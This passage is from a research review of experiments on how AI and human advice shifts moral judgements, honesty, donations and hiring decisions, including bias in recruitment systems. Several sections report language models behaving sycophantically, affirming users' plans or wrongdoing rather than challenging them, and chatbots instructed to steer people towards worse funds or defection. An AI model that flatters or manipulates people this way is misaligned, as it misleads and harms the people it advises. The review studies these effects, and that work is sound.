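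Wolff reports the results as odds ratios. The odds of a choice are its probability divided by the probability of the alternative, and an odds ratio compares them between two groups. Deontological advice from the AI had an odds ratio of 1.75, meaning that it raised the odds of a deontological choice by 75 per cent. For a typical participant and dilemma, the ratios correspond to roughly these percentages:

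| Choice | Advice | No adviser | AI adviser | Human adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | For it | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Deontological | Against it (utilitarian) | 42% | 42% | 44% |
| Selfish | For it | 37% | 50% | 47% |
| Selfish | Against it (altruistic) | 37% | 31% | 27% |

In the first study, only the deontological advice shifted people's judgments. Wolff suggests that an argument for sacrificing someone draws attention to the harm and so puts people off. The difference may also come from the comparison with people who got no advice. If reading any advice makes people think a little more about moral rules, the utilitarian argument could cancel that effect and leave their judgments unchanged. The train-or-bus question also makes the result harder to interpret, because it isn't clear which option duty would require.

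The second study does not show the same pattern. Compared with no advice, the AI's selfish advice shifted people's choices about twice as far as its altruistic advice did, while the human adviser's two kinds of advice had about the same effect. When Wolff removed people who had taken part twice, the effect of the AI's altruistic advice was no longer quite significant (p = 0.062), but its selfish advice still had a clear effect. Wolff concludes that altruistic advice had the stronger influence, partly because participants followed it more often. But about 63 per cent of people would have made the altruistic choice without any advice, so many of those who followed it would have made the same choice anyway.

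There is no good reason to think that people reliably resist advice to be selfish. A recruiter might be as easily influenced by software when it recommends the option that suits her as when it recommends the generous one.

### When advisers disagree, and when people have already decided

Managers often get advice from a colleague as well as from the software. In Wolff's third study, 361 participants faced two sacrificial and two everyday dilemmas. For each dilemma, they received advice from an AI and advice from a human, whose photograph appeared beside it. The two advisers sometimes agreed and sometimes recommended opposite options.

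When both advisers recommended the utilitarian option in a sacrificial dilemma, the odds of choosing it were 8.39 times as high as when both recommended the deontological one. In the everyday dilemmas, the odds of a selfish choice were 5.67 times as high when both advisers recommended it as when both recommended the altruistic one. These ratios compare one piece of advice with its opposite, so they are not directly comparable with the much smaller ratios in the first two studies, which compared advice with none. They are also imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 8.39 ratio runs from about 2 to 34.

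The share of choices that matched the advice gives a fairer comparison. The direction of the advice was random, so a participant who ignored it would match it about half the time. With one adviser, average match rates in the first two studies were between 54 and 59 per cent. When two advisers agreed, the rates for the four dilemmas were between 61 and 68 per cent. A second opinion may make advice more persuasive, although the dilemmas and participants also differed. If so, a recruiter may give a software recommendation more weight because a colleague seems to support it independently, when the colleague has already seen the recommendation and is only repeating it.

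When the advisers disagreed, neither had a consistent advantage. Participants sided with the AI between 45 and 52 per cent of the time, depending on the dilemma, and with the human between 43 and 52 per cent. The remaining answers were at the midpoint of the scale. People tended to side with the adviser they rated as more helpful, but they gave those ratings after deciding, so they may have called an adviser helpful because it agreed with them. In the sacrificial dilemmas, participants were less likely to side with the AI when the person in the photograph was of their own sex.

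The fourth study tested whether advice can undo a decision. Its 356 participants decided each of four dilemmas, received advice that supported or opposed their choice, and then said whether they would decide the same way again. Opposing advice made them less likely to stand by their choice, whether it came from an AI or a human. Opposing advice had the most effect on people who had made a selfish or utilitarian choice. People who had refused to sacrifice someone often dismissed advice to do so. The pattern resembles that in the first study. One possible reason is that people who had chosen the less socially approved option were already less sure of it.

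Writing down a decision before looking at the recommendation therefore doesn't fully protect a manager from its influence. It would at least leave a record of what she thought first, which the participants who saw the advice straight away didn't have.

### Agreeing aloud and agreeing in private

In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, the adaptation of Asch's experiments, participants in Russia answered 18 dilemmas aloud and then recorded their answers privately on a form. The human majority was six people on a video call who worked for the researchers. The AI was a robotic voice. Participants believed it was autonomous, but a hidden assistant was playing recordings. Its explanations were a sentence or two of moral philosophy. One group faced the majority and two groups heard the AI, with 41 or 42 people in each, and a fourth group answered alone.

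The researchers concluded that participants conformed about as much to the AI that gave reasons as to the human majority, and less to the AI that gave only answers. However, their measure is hard to interpret. They describe it as the distance between a participant's answers and those of the people who answered alone, and they treat a small distance as a sign of conformity. But the answers from the AI and the majority were meant to contradict what people said when alone, so on that description a small distance should mean that a participant had resisted.

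Interviews with some of the participants fit the researchers' conclusion better than the opposite one. People who heard only the AI's answers called it a "soulless machine" or thought it needed more training. Several who heard its reasons said it knew moral norms and had made the issue clearer, but insisted that the decision had been their own. The interviews illustrate how people responded, but they can't reliably show how many changed their answers.

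Among people who faced the human majority, 56 per cent of spoken answers differed from the ones on the private form, compared with 2.6 per cent for the AI that gave reasons and 0.8 per cent for the AI that did not. Many people evidently said what the group wanted to hear and kept their own opinion. The AI produced hardly any agreement that was only spoken, so if it did influence people, it probably influenced what they thought. The low figures don't prove that it did, because the spoken and written answers of people who ignore an adviser also match.

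### Does it matter that the adviser is a machine?

Psychologists call it algorithm aversion when people give a machine's advice less weight than the same advice from a human, and algorithm appreciation when they give it more. There is good evidence that people are wary of machines in moral matters. In nine studies by Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2018), which Wolff reviews, people objected to machines making moral decisions in medicine, law and driving, even when the decisions turned out well.

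This does not contradict the evidence that machine advice influences people. Bigman and Gray asked who should decide, and a recruiter can believe that software should never choose whom to hire and still be swayed when it recommends someone. A study can also find that machine advice has less influence than human advice without showing that it has none. In the first friend-and-stranger study, the human's advice shifted 20 per cent of choices and the algorithm's shifted 14 per cent. Even if that 6-point difference were real, the algorithm's advice would still have had a 14-point effect.

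Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues (2022), in *Capable but Amoral?*, ran an experiment that varied whether an expert was a human or an AI, and whether the expert advised the participant or made the decision. Participants considered the human more morally trustworthy and the AI more capable, and they accepted the AI's recommendations and decisions more often than the human's. People's stated views of a machine's moral standing are evidently a poor guide to whether they will accept its advice or decisions.

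Most of the other comparisons found no clear difference between human and machine advisers. One exception was Wolff's second study, in which participants were more likely to follow altruistic advice from the human source than from the AI when a dilemma involved a stranger. The study found no such difference for friends and relatives, although Wolff had expected one there. The human source was the majority of people in a survey, so the result may reflect the influence of popular opinion more than a preference for human advice.

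These experiments also give the two advisers the same or very similar words, which is the right way to isolate the effect of the label. In an office, the words would differ. A colleague who knows the recruiter can mention last year's bad appointment and look disappointed if she disagrees, while a language model can produce a fluent argument for any shortlist within seconds. Finding that the same words have equal influence under either label therefore doesn't tell us whether the colleague or the model would sway her more.

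### How far do these results apply to managers?

None of these studies specifically recruited managers. The American participants in the 2022 studies earned $1.25 for about five minutes' work, and many of Wolff's were students who could earn course credit. Some participants may have managed staff, but the studies did not analyse managers separately. Experience could make a manager harder to sway, because she has seen appointments go wrong and has her own views about what makes a good electrician. It could also make her easier to sway if the software has usually been right.

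The invented recruiter had little to go on besides her belief that the stranger was more suitable. A real recruiter has CVs, interviews and references, and her employer may have a rule about hiring friends, so a single line of advice might matter less. But if she has forty applications to read in a morning, she might rely on it more than someone considering one short story.

Secrecy is another difference. Krügel and colleagues promised that nobody would learn whether the recruiter took the advice, so that she would feel advised and not controlled. In many firms, the software keeps a record. A manager may have to explain herself if she overrides it and makes a bad appointment, or if she follows it and ends up in front of an employment tribunal. Experiments that remove these consequences can't show how managers would weigh them.

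People can also say they would turn down a friend without having to do it. If everyone exaggerates their own fairness to the same degree, the difference between people given opposite advice may remain. But that difference could still shrink or grow when the choice has financial consequences, which is why some researchers have run experiments with real money.

The advisers in these studies were not expert systems with written rules either. Krügel and colleagues deliberately studied learning algorithms, and they point out that users of a rule-based system could check whether they agree with its rules. The recruiter in the electrician's case, for example, could find the rule about career gaps and decide it was unfair. Participants in these experiments had no such rule to examine, so the results don't show how often a manager would look for one, or whether finding it would change her mind.

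## Does advice change behaviour when something is at stake?

Suppose the recruiter earns a bonus for every vacancy she fills within 30 days. She has offered the electrician's job to applicant A, who would probably turn it down if they knew how many night shifts it involves, so she is tempted to call the shifts "occasional". She could condemn this in a questionnaire without losing any money, but being candid with a real applicant may cost her the bonus.

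Advice can therefore change the manager's judgement without changing her conduct. If software convinces her that misleading A is worse than she had thought, the bonus may still outweigh her discomfort. A recommendation can also give her an excuse to act differently without changing her judgement.

### Advice about a private die roll

Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms*, asked 1,817 people to roll a die in private and report the number. Each point reported was worth £0.50, so a 6 was worth £3, although only one participant in ten received the money. Since nobody else saw the die, the researchers couldn't tell who had lied. But honest reports should average 3.5, so a group with a clearly higher average must include some liars.

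The researchers first had 367 other people write the advice. Some could earn £3 if a reader reported honestly, and others if a reader reported a 6. The researchers then trained GPT-J, a small language model of the time, on these texts. They screened the human and machine texts in the same way and kept 20 that encouraged honesty and 20 that encouraged reporting a 6 from each source.

Each participant read one text or, in the control group, none. Some learned whether a human or an algorithm had written it, while others learned only that the chances were 50–50. This made nine conditions, with the following average reports:

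| Advice | Writer | Source not disclosed | Source disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.99 | – |
| Be honest | GPT-J | 4.01 | 4.07 |
| Be honest | Human | 3.93 | 3.88 |
| Lie | GPT-J | 4.60 | 4.62 |
| Lie | Human | 4.59 | 4.59 |

People lied even without advice, and advice to lie made them lie more. When the source was undisclosed, GPT-J's advice to lie raised the share of people who reported a 6 from 21 to 32 per cent. Human advice raised it to 39 per cent, but the difference between the two sources was not significant. Advice from writers who earned whatever their reader earned had a similar effect to advice from writers who were paid only for a 6.

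Advice to be honest had no detectable effect. This may be because nearly everyone already knows that lying for money is wrong, so a reminder adds little, whereas advice to lie gives people permission they lacked. Evidence for such an asymmetry in hypothetical dilemmas is mixed.

Advice to be honest may also have had less effect partly because reports had less room to fall than to rise. Without advice, the average report was 2.01 points below the maximum of 6 but only 0.49 above the honest average of 3.5. GPT-J's advice to lie closed about 30 per cent of the distance to 6. If its advice to be honest had closed 30 per cent of the distance to 3.5, the average would have fallen by only 0.15. Advice to lie clearly changed reports more, but the experiment can't rule out a fall of 0.15 from advice to be honest, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for that effect runs from a fall of 0.28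 to a rise of 0.31.

The advice also affected what people thought of lying. Among those who knew the source, people advised to lie rated over-reporting as more justifiable than people advised to be honest did (41 against 28 on a scale from 0 to 100), as well as more appropriate (34 against 26) and more common (76 against 67). Participants gave these ratings after reporting their own number, so some may have been defending what they had just done. Even people advised to lie considered it, on average, closer to wrong than right. Advice may also serve as an excuse to others, since observers in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* punished selfish choices less when advice had encouraged them.

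The danger for the recruiter is that software will recommend the profitable option she already has doubts about, even if nobody designed it to corrupt her. Leib and colleagues point out that some firms use software to analyse recorded sales calls and advise staff on selling more, and that such software could detect that deceiving customers is profitable. A recruitment tool that learns from accepted offers could likewise detect that vague descriptions of night shifts get more offers accepted. Reminding her to be candid might do little to offset this, because she probably already knows she should be. However, an extra point on the die was worth only 50p, and the lie had no identifiable victim. A real bonus would tempt her more, but she might also be more reluctant to mislead someone she has met.

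### Splitting a possible £97 with a charity

A later experiment replaced the written advice with a conversation. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered about 420 people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. The researchers promised to carry out a winner's decision. They randomly assigned participants to discuss the decision in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, discuss it with another participant, or decide without advice.

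On average, people who talked to the model gave £25.8, those who talked to a human gave £28.3, and those without advice gave £30.4. None of these differences was significant.

This result does not show that the model had no effect. The £4.60 gap between the model's group and the group without advice has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about £10 less to £1 more. The researchers calculated that their data were 2.4 times as likely if there was no effect as under the alternative they tested, which is only weak support for no effect. Only the people with an adviser stated a provisional amount first, which may have weakened the effect of the advice.

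The lack of a clear effect is still surprising, because participants rated the model 5.64 out of 7 for trustworthiness, against 4.35 for the human advisers, and found its advice much more convincing. The model wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, about eight times as many as the humans, and more often gave facts about the charity and reasons for its recommendations.

The transcripts suggest why this had so little effect. The model affirmed the participant's plan in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for the human advisers, and it never openly challenged a plan. Researchers use the term sycophancy for an adviser's tendency to agree with or reassure the person asking. The specific donations the model suggested averaged £36.7, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.9. But when the researchers had the model make the donation decision itself, with no participant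 involved, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts.

So a firm can't reliably predict an assistant's advice by testing the assistant on its own. Cheung, Maier and Lieder's tests of moral bias have the same problem, because a model that favours inaction when tested alone may give quite different advice to a manager who has already said what she wants to do.

If the recruiter tells a similar assistant that she plans to call the night shifts occasional, its response may do little to change her plan. Khalil, who wanted managers to keep their own judgement, might find this reassuring. But an adviser that supports good and bad plans alike can't correct the bad ones. Keeping part of a lottery prize is also acceptable, so the experiment doesn't show how often the model would affirm a plan to deceive someone.

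### Does it matter whether the adviser has an assigned direction?

A difference in the advice could explain the two experiments' results. Leib's team chose fixed texts that argued for honesty or for lying. Maier's team told the model what the decision was and asked it to stay on topic, but didn't tell it to argue for giving or keeping the money. The model could adapt its advice to each participant. If it encouraged generous people to give and cautious people to keep more, the averages would hardly change.

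Sample size is probably a smaller part of the explanation. The effect of GPT-J's advice to lie, measured relative to how much people's answers varied, would be about £10 in the donation experiment. That is at the very edge of the range consistent with Maier's data.

Experiments in which a chatbot was told to push people towards a particular choice support this explanation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used a similar decision, donating real money to charity after a text conversation, but their AI was trying to raise money. It was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. This suggests that a machine can influence people even in a live conversation with real money at stake.

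The same team's experiments on political attitudes suggest that AI persuades partly by supplying a lot of information quickly. When the AI had to write at human speed and length, it lost its advantage over champion debaters who had practised against it. But Maier's model also supplied plenty of facts and had no clear effect on donations. Information may have more influence when it all supports the same conclusion.

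The fundraising result also limits what we can conclude from the die experiment. An AI can move people towards the less selfish option, at least when that option is a donation and the AI argues for it at length. Honesty may be different, because most people already know that lying is wrong, while a fundraiser can tell them something new about a charity.

In *AI Advice and Cooperation*, Aharon, Ploner and Soraperra (2024) had 500 people play a game for money. Each player earned 5 points if both cooperated and 2 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 7 and the other player 1. Each point was worth 10p. Four-fifths of the participants could first chat for four minutes with ChatGPT, which had instructions to promote either cooperation or defection. The advice moved choices in the promoted direction among people who knew about the instructions, but only advice to defect had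 a clear effect among those who didn't.

The size of the shift is clearest among people who asked for advice and got the kind the chatbot was meant to give. Estimates by Aharon and colleagues imply that about 79 per cent of this group would cooperate without a chatbot, 27 to 36 per cent after advice to defect, and 90 to 93 per cent after advice to cooperate. These figures probably overstate the effect on everyone, because people who ask for advice may be easier to influence than those who don't. Cooperation, like honesty in the die experiment, also had little room to rise. Defecting isn't necessarily selfish here, because participants knew that the other player had the same chatbot, so someone advised to defect had reason to expect the other player to defect too.

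*Chatbot or Humanaut* (Babin and Chauhan, 2026) fits the explanation less well. Babin and Chauhan gave people advice from a chatbot or a person on three games with small payments. In the first, two players both did best if each trusted the other to cooperate. In the second, players contributed to a shared fund, and in the third, one player divided money with somebody who had no say. Both kinds of advice made people more cooperative or generous, but human advice had a larger effect. With human advice, the chance of choosing the cooperative option in the first game rose by 14 per cent, contributions to the fund rose by 19 per cent and gifts rose by 8 per cent.

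Nobody had told the AI which choice to favour. Its advice, printed in an appendix to an earlier version of *Chatbot or Humanaut* (Babin and Chauhan, 2024), mostly lists considerations on both sides. For the game about dividing money, it mentions that an equal split might feel fair and that giving nothing would earn the most. If advice could change behaviour only when the AI had been told which choice to favour, this advice should have had no effect.

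Advice can therefore change behaviour even when the adviser has not been told which choice to favour, perhaps because a mention of fairness reminds people of something they had overlooked. But these texts were written in advance, so they could not shift towards what each reader already wanted, as the model in Maier's experiment apparently did. That adaptation may explain the missing effect in Maier's experiment better than the lack of an assigned direction does. None of these experiments tested this directly by giving the same model different instructions at random, with the same donation at stake.

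Human advice may have had a stronger effect because it was more specific and referred more to social norms, rather than because it came from a human. Some participants also chose their source, and those who chose a human may have been more cooperative from the start.

A balanced list of considerations might help a recruiter with a doubtful plan if the list mentions the applicant's interests before she has said what she wants to do. Of the three games, the gift game is closest to her situation because the other person can't respond, but it also showed the smallest gain.

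### Advice that takes the manager's side

Suppose the recruiter did describe the night shifts as occasional, and A complains three weeks into the job. The recruiter can apologise and try to change the rota, or decide that A should have asked more questions. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how advice affects people in conflicts like this.

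The researchers first measured how often 11 language models affirmed what users had done. On general requests for advice, the models did so 48 per cent more often than humans. On 2,000 posts from an online forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models affirmed the poster's actions in 51 per cent of cases on average.

Three experiments with 2,405 people then compared advice that affirmed the person's actions with advice that criticised them. In two, participants imagined being in a conflict that the forum had judged to be their fault. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot. Participants rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. The table shows how the ratings of people who got affirming advice differed from those of people who got critical advice, in points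 on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral wording | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, adviser labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real past conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. Seventy-five per cent of those who received critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who received affirming advice. Writing a letter is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, but an apology written for researchers is easier than one made to a colleague. The effects were smallest for real conflicts. This may be because people hold firmer views about their own disputes than about imaginary ones, or because a chat and a written reply differ in how much they persuade.

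Sycophantic advice made a clear difference in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, but a largely sycophantic adviser made none in Maier and colleagues'. The choice of comparison may explain this, because Cheng and colleagues compared affirmation with criticism and had no group without advice. If affirmation doesn't change people's minds and criticism makes them reconsider, the effects of affirming advice would differ greatly from those of critical advice but little from those of no advice. Maier and colleagues also found no significant increase in how confident people were about their donations after talking to the model. Still, a person who feels guilty about a quarrel may gain more from reassurance than someone deciding how much to give away, so affirmation could do harm of its own in a conflict.

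In either case, the recruiter would be better served by an adviser willing to tell her that she misled A, but she may not choose one. Participants rated affirming advice as 9 to 15 per cent better in quality and were more inclined to return to the adviser that gave it. In the experiment that varied the adviser's label, affirmation also had more effect on people who considered the adviser objective. Managers who regard their software as neutral may therefore be the most reassured by it. A firm that picks an assistant by how much managers like it may end up with one that rarely questions a profitable plan.

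### Does it help to disclose the source?

The AI Act requires chatbots to identify themselves as machines. This may be worthwhile for other reasons, but there is little evidence that it weakens the influence of advice. In the die experiment, when GPT-J had written the advice to lie, the average report was 4.62 with disclosure and 4.60 without it. Participants who weren't told the source could not work it out, since only half of their guesses were right. But they knew there was an even chance that a machine had written the advice, so the comparison doesn't show how people would react if that possibility had never occurred to them.

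Cheng and colleagues gave people identical replies to an imagined conflict, labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. Participants trusted the reply less when the label was AI, but the label had no significant effect on how strongly they felt they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends.

People who knew about the chatbot's instructions were still influenced by it, contrary to what Aharon and colleagues had predicted. Disclosing what the adviser is trying to achieve should be more useful, because it gives people a specific reason for doubt, but the game is a difficult test of this. Both players knew that the other had been told the same thing, so a participant could distrust the chatbot and still follow its advice to defect because they expected the other player to defect.

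An investment experiment avoids this problem. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two virtual funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by over 20 percentage points, and a chatbot that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. The influence was just as strong when the researchers said the chatbot belonged to a bank and disclosed the bank's interest. Promoting the worse fund steered participants against their own interests. The recruiter would have even less reason to resist a tool whose vendor earns a fee for each filled vacancy, because its advice would also bring her closer to her bonus.

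## Do managers and other professionals respond in the same way?

The experiments with dice, donations and quarrels did not select participants for management experience. Experience could make managers less likely to follow the software's advice, or more likely if it has usually been right. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) cites experiments by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI's advice was good, but benefited from lower-quality advice. He took this as evidence that recruiters "fall asleep at the wheel" when the software is good.

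Workplace rules may give a manager grounds to refuse bad advice, and having to answer for her decisions could make her either more careful or more inclined to follow the software. She also decides many similar cases, while most participants in the experiments faced only a few. She therefore has a chance to notice patterns in the advice, such as low ratings for applicants with career gaps. But an influence too small to notice in any one hiring decision can also add up, over many decisions, to a large difference in how often different groups of applicants are hired.

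A manager's response may depend heavily on whether she sees that a decision has an ethical side. She can see it if somebody tells her that the software penalises people who left work to look after a child, but not if the screen shows "retention risk" and she thinks she is only filling a vacancy. The dilemmas about friends and trolleys made the ethical issue obvious, but at work it often looks like an ordinary business choice.

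### Hiring and lending with a fair or a discriminatory system

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory system. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. It began with 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany, who played the part of applicants. They spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers and got 61 sums right on average. They also received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and could return as much of it as they liked. They returned 108 points on average.

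The researchers used these results to train a "generic" and a "fair" system for hiring, and another pair for lending. The generic systems used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality to predict who would be in the top 30 per cent. The fair systems used the same information except gender and nationality. Leaving these out reduced accuracy from about 91 to 84.5 per cent, although both figures are probably too high because the researchers set no applicants aside for a final test. Both generic systems strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

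In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals each made twelve choices between two applicants. A fair system advised 474 of them, a generic system advised 477, and 460 had no advice. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the longer account of the study, reports that about 95 per cent were managers in the ordinary sense, in that they supervised at least one person. The job and the bank were artificial, but the applicants and the money were real. Recruiters earned more if the person they hired had done more sums, and bankers earned whatever the borrower had returned.

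Users of the generic hiring system could see the ethical issue, because the researchers told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also graded each characteristic. In one example, the man received two plus signs for his gender and the woman received two minus signs. But discrimination also paid slightly better. The applicants the generic system recommended had done 64.8 sums on average, compared with 61.2 for those the fair system recommended, a difference worth about 60 cents to a recruiter at the experiment's rates.

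### How far did the professionals follow the advice?

Even when the two applicants' overall grades were two steps apart, the professionals chose the better-graded one only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The fair system's grades had no more influence than the generic system's, although the researchers had expected people to follow the fair system more.

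The professionals rarely followed the AI's advice, and they followed fair and discriminatory advice equally often. The Commission's own summaries seem to disagree about this result because each emphasizes a different part of it. The EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) reports that the professionals "largely ignored AI advice", while its *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that they were just as likely to follow a system whether or not its makers had programmed it for fairness.

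However, "largely ignored" understates the influence of the advice. If the order of the applicants on the screen made no difference, an applicant's chance of being chosen was about 10 percentage points higher when the system strongly favoured that applicant than when it strongly favoured the other. In the friend-and-stranger experiments by Krügel and colleagues, an algorithm's advice shifted the public's choices by 11 to 21 points. Some of the 10 points would have appeared without any advice, because the professionals and the systems both favoured applicants with good interviews and high incomes. But a better grade from the system still raised an applicant's chances after the researchers controlled for such characteristics.

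A weak influence can matter if the original gap between groups is small. Regression estimates in the longer report imply that, without advice, a woman had about a 54 per cent chance of being chosen over an otherwise similar man. This advantage disappeared among professionals who used a fair system. According to the conference paper, it turned into discrimination against women among those who used a generic system. The longer report finds this reversal only among male professionals, and describes the average result as a smaller bias against men. The generic systems clearly moved choices towards men, but it is less clear that they left women at a disadvantage overall.

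The results for nationality were worse. By the same estimates, German professionals without advice had about a 44 per cent chance of choosing an Italian over a similar German, while Italian professionals had about a 51 per cent chance. The fair systems didn't change the Germans' preference. The generic systems moved choices against Italians, even though the professionals could reject every recommendation. One analysis in the longer report found a larger shift among the Italian professionals, who had shown no bias against Italians without advice, but another passage describes the Germans as more influenced, so it is uncertain which group the advice swayed more.

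It is also unclear why the fair systems removed the gender gap. The screen described gender as irrelevant, which may have led professionals to give it less weight. But it also described nationality as irrelevant, and German professionals still preferred Germans. Human review did not remove the generic systems' bias, and it added a bias that the fair systems did not have.

Gaudeul and colleagues attribute the low rate of agreement to algorithm aversion. The experiment can't establish this because nobody received the same advice from a human. The professionals may have been reluctant to take advice from anyone, or may have found the task too strange to take seriously. Professionals who received no advice earned no more than they would have by choosing at random. Years of interviewing are little help in guessing from people's age and income how many sums they can do in five minutes. The experiment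 was therefore not a good test of whether expertise protects against bad advice.

More worryingly, the professionals rated the generic systems just as fair as the fair ones, despite the researchers' warning. How much they said they had relied on the advice was also not clearly related to how much they had followed it. A visible ethical issue may therefore have little effect if people read the warning and then concentrate on picking the best applicant.

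Thirteen of the professionals later gave interviews. They tended to see themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. One German participant described a workable rule under which staff may depart from the software's estimate of a borrower's risk if they can justify it, for instance because they have spoken to the customer.

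### Biased recommendations about similar CVs

Advice had much more influence in an American experiment on hiring. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose three of five invented candidates to interview, based on their CVs. Each participant did this for up to four jobs, with four minutes for each. The jobs ranged from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. All the candidates were men, and the researchers signalled race through names and membership of student and ethnic societies. Each participant compared White candidates with Black, Asian or Hispanic ones.

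The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations so they could control the bias. In the moderate condition, the simulated system favoured White candidates as often as real language models had in a screening test, which was about 83 per cent of the time when the comparison was with Black candidates. In the severe condition, it recommended every White candidate and nobody else for high-status jobs, and did the opposite for low-status jobs. Other versions reversed these patterns.

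Without advice, or with unbiased advice, people chose White and other candidates at equal rates. With biased advice, they favoured whichever group the system favoured, up to 90 per cent of the time. They did so whether the advice matched or contradicted common stereotypes about race and status, so they weren't just using it as an excuse for a prejudice they already had.

The 90 per cent can't be compared directly with the 55 per cent in the European experiment. The American figure is the estimated probability that more than half of a participant's choices came from the favoured group, whereas the European figure is the share of individual choices that matched a recommendation. The candidates also differed less in the American experiment, because the researchers had asked 40 people to rate the work histories and kept those with the most similar scores. When candidates are about equally good,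 a recommendation may be the only obvious reason to choose one over another. The European applicants differed in education, income and interview score, which gave the professionals other reasons to choose between them.

Real shortlists contain both easy and close decisions, and advice probably has the most influence on the close ones. For example, a recruiter may reject a software recommendation to hire an unlicensed electrician but still follow the software's recommendation when choosing between two similarly qualified applicants.

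Wilson and colleagues didn't restrict the experiment to recruiters, but they asked participants about their hiring experience. People who had hired before were not detectably more resistant to the biased advice. This is the closest any of these studies comes to comparing professionals with the public on the same task. The finding is only suggestive, because the analysis was exploratory and people who have hired someone don't necessarily do it for a living. Participants could also be influenced by the recommendations even when they thought them poor or unimportant.

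Before they saw the CVs, some participants took an implicit association test, which measured how quickly they connected race with status. Taking the test first made them 13 per cent more likely to select candidates who did not fit the stereotype for a job. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes this as a 13 per cent drop in bias and suggests that firms could include such tests in training. But choosing those candidates more often doesn't necessarily mean relying less on the software, because the software recommended them in some conditions.

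The direction of bias in real systems can also change. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 language models pairs of CVs for 24,024 job postings and found that racial and gender bias reversed between generations of models. No human made decisions in that study. But if recruiters follow a bias in either direction, as Wilson's participants did, a software update could change which applicants a firm favours without anyone at the firm choosing that change.

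### Recruiters at work in Denmark

Kaya and Bogers studied recruiters filling real vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Between April 2023 and July 2025, a system suggested 100 candidates for each vacancy before the recruiter began searching a database of more than 180,000 CVs. The recruiter could look through the suggestions or skip them. The analysis covered 58,765 vacancies, and recruiters contacted an average of about 23 people per vacancy. The researchers don't know who got the jobs.

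The ethical issue was largely hidden from recruiters. Jobindex removes names, photographs, dates of birth and gender from what they see, so nobody was knowingly choosing between a man and a woman. A gap between men and women can still appear because their careers tend to differ. The system may also have learned from choices that recruiters made when they could still see names and photographs.

To measure the gap, Kaya and Bogers divided the share of women in the database whom recruiters contacted by the same share for men. A ratio of 1 means equal rates, and a ratio of 0.81 means recruiters contacted 81 women for every 100 men from equally large groups. For the automatic system, they calculated what would have happened if Jobindex had contacted the top candidates on each list.

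| How the candidates were selected | Women's rate relative to men's |
|---|---|
| Recruiter skipped the suggestions and searched manually | 0.81 |
| Automatic system alone | 0.70 |
| Recruiter looked at the suggestions and also searched | 0.85 |
| – candidates contacted from the suggestions | 0.79 |
| – candidates found by searching afterwards | 0.88 |

If the recruiters had accepted the system's ranking, the combined result would have been close to 0.70. They evidently did not, and the people they contacted from its suggestions were better balanced than the top of its list. The ratio also rose as recruiters looked more closely at candidates. In manual searches, it rose from 0.69 for the CVs they were shown to 0.81 for the people they contacted.

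Kaya and Bogers conclude that human and machine together are more than the sum of their parts. The evidence for that is weaker, because recruiters decided for themselves when to look at the suggestions, partly according to the industry and how hard the vacancy seemed. The automatic lists show that this matters. Their ratio was 0.71 for the vacancies where recruiters looked at the suggestions and 0.70 for all vacancies, which implies roughly 0.68 for those where recruiters skipped them. The same system produced less balanced lists for the skipped vacancies before any recruiter had done anything. That difference of about 0.03 is most of the 0.04 by which the combined method seemed to beat manual searching. (The text of the paper gives a difference of 0.06, but this doesn't match the averages in its table.)

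The ratios don't measure discrimination directly either, because they use everyone in the database as the comparison group, not only people qualified for the vacancy. A separate analysis compared candidates within each occupation. Among electricians, where men had 81 per cent of the CVs, women were contacted at 0.59 times the rate of men.

The recruiters may have corrected the system more than the professionals in the European experiment did because the task was different. Recruiters using the Danish system could contact both A and B instead of choosing between them, and then keep searching for people the system had missed. They also did the work every day, and the share of balanced selections rose over the 27 months when they used the suggestions. Kaya and Bogers think recruiters may have learned the system's weaknesses, though they didn't test this.

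### When the manager knows that the choice is an ethical one

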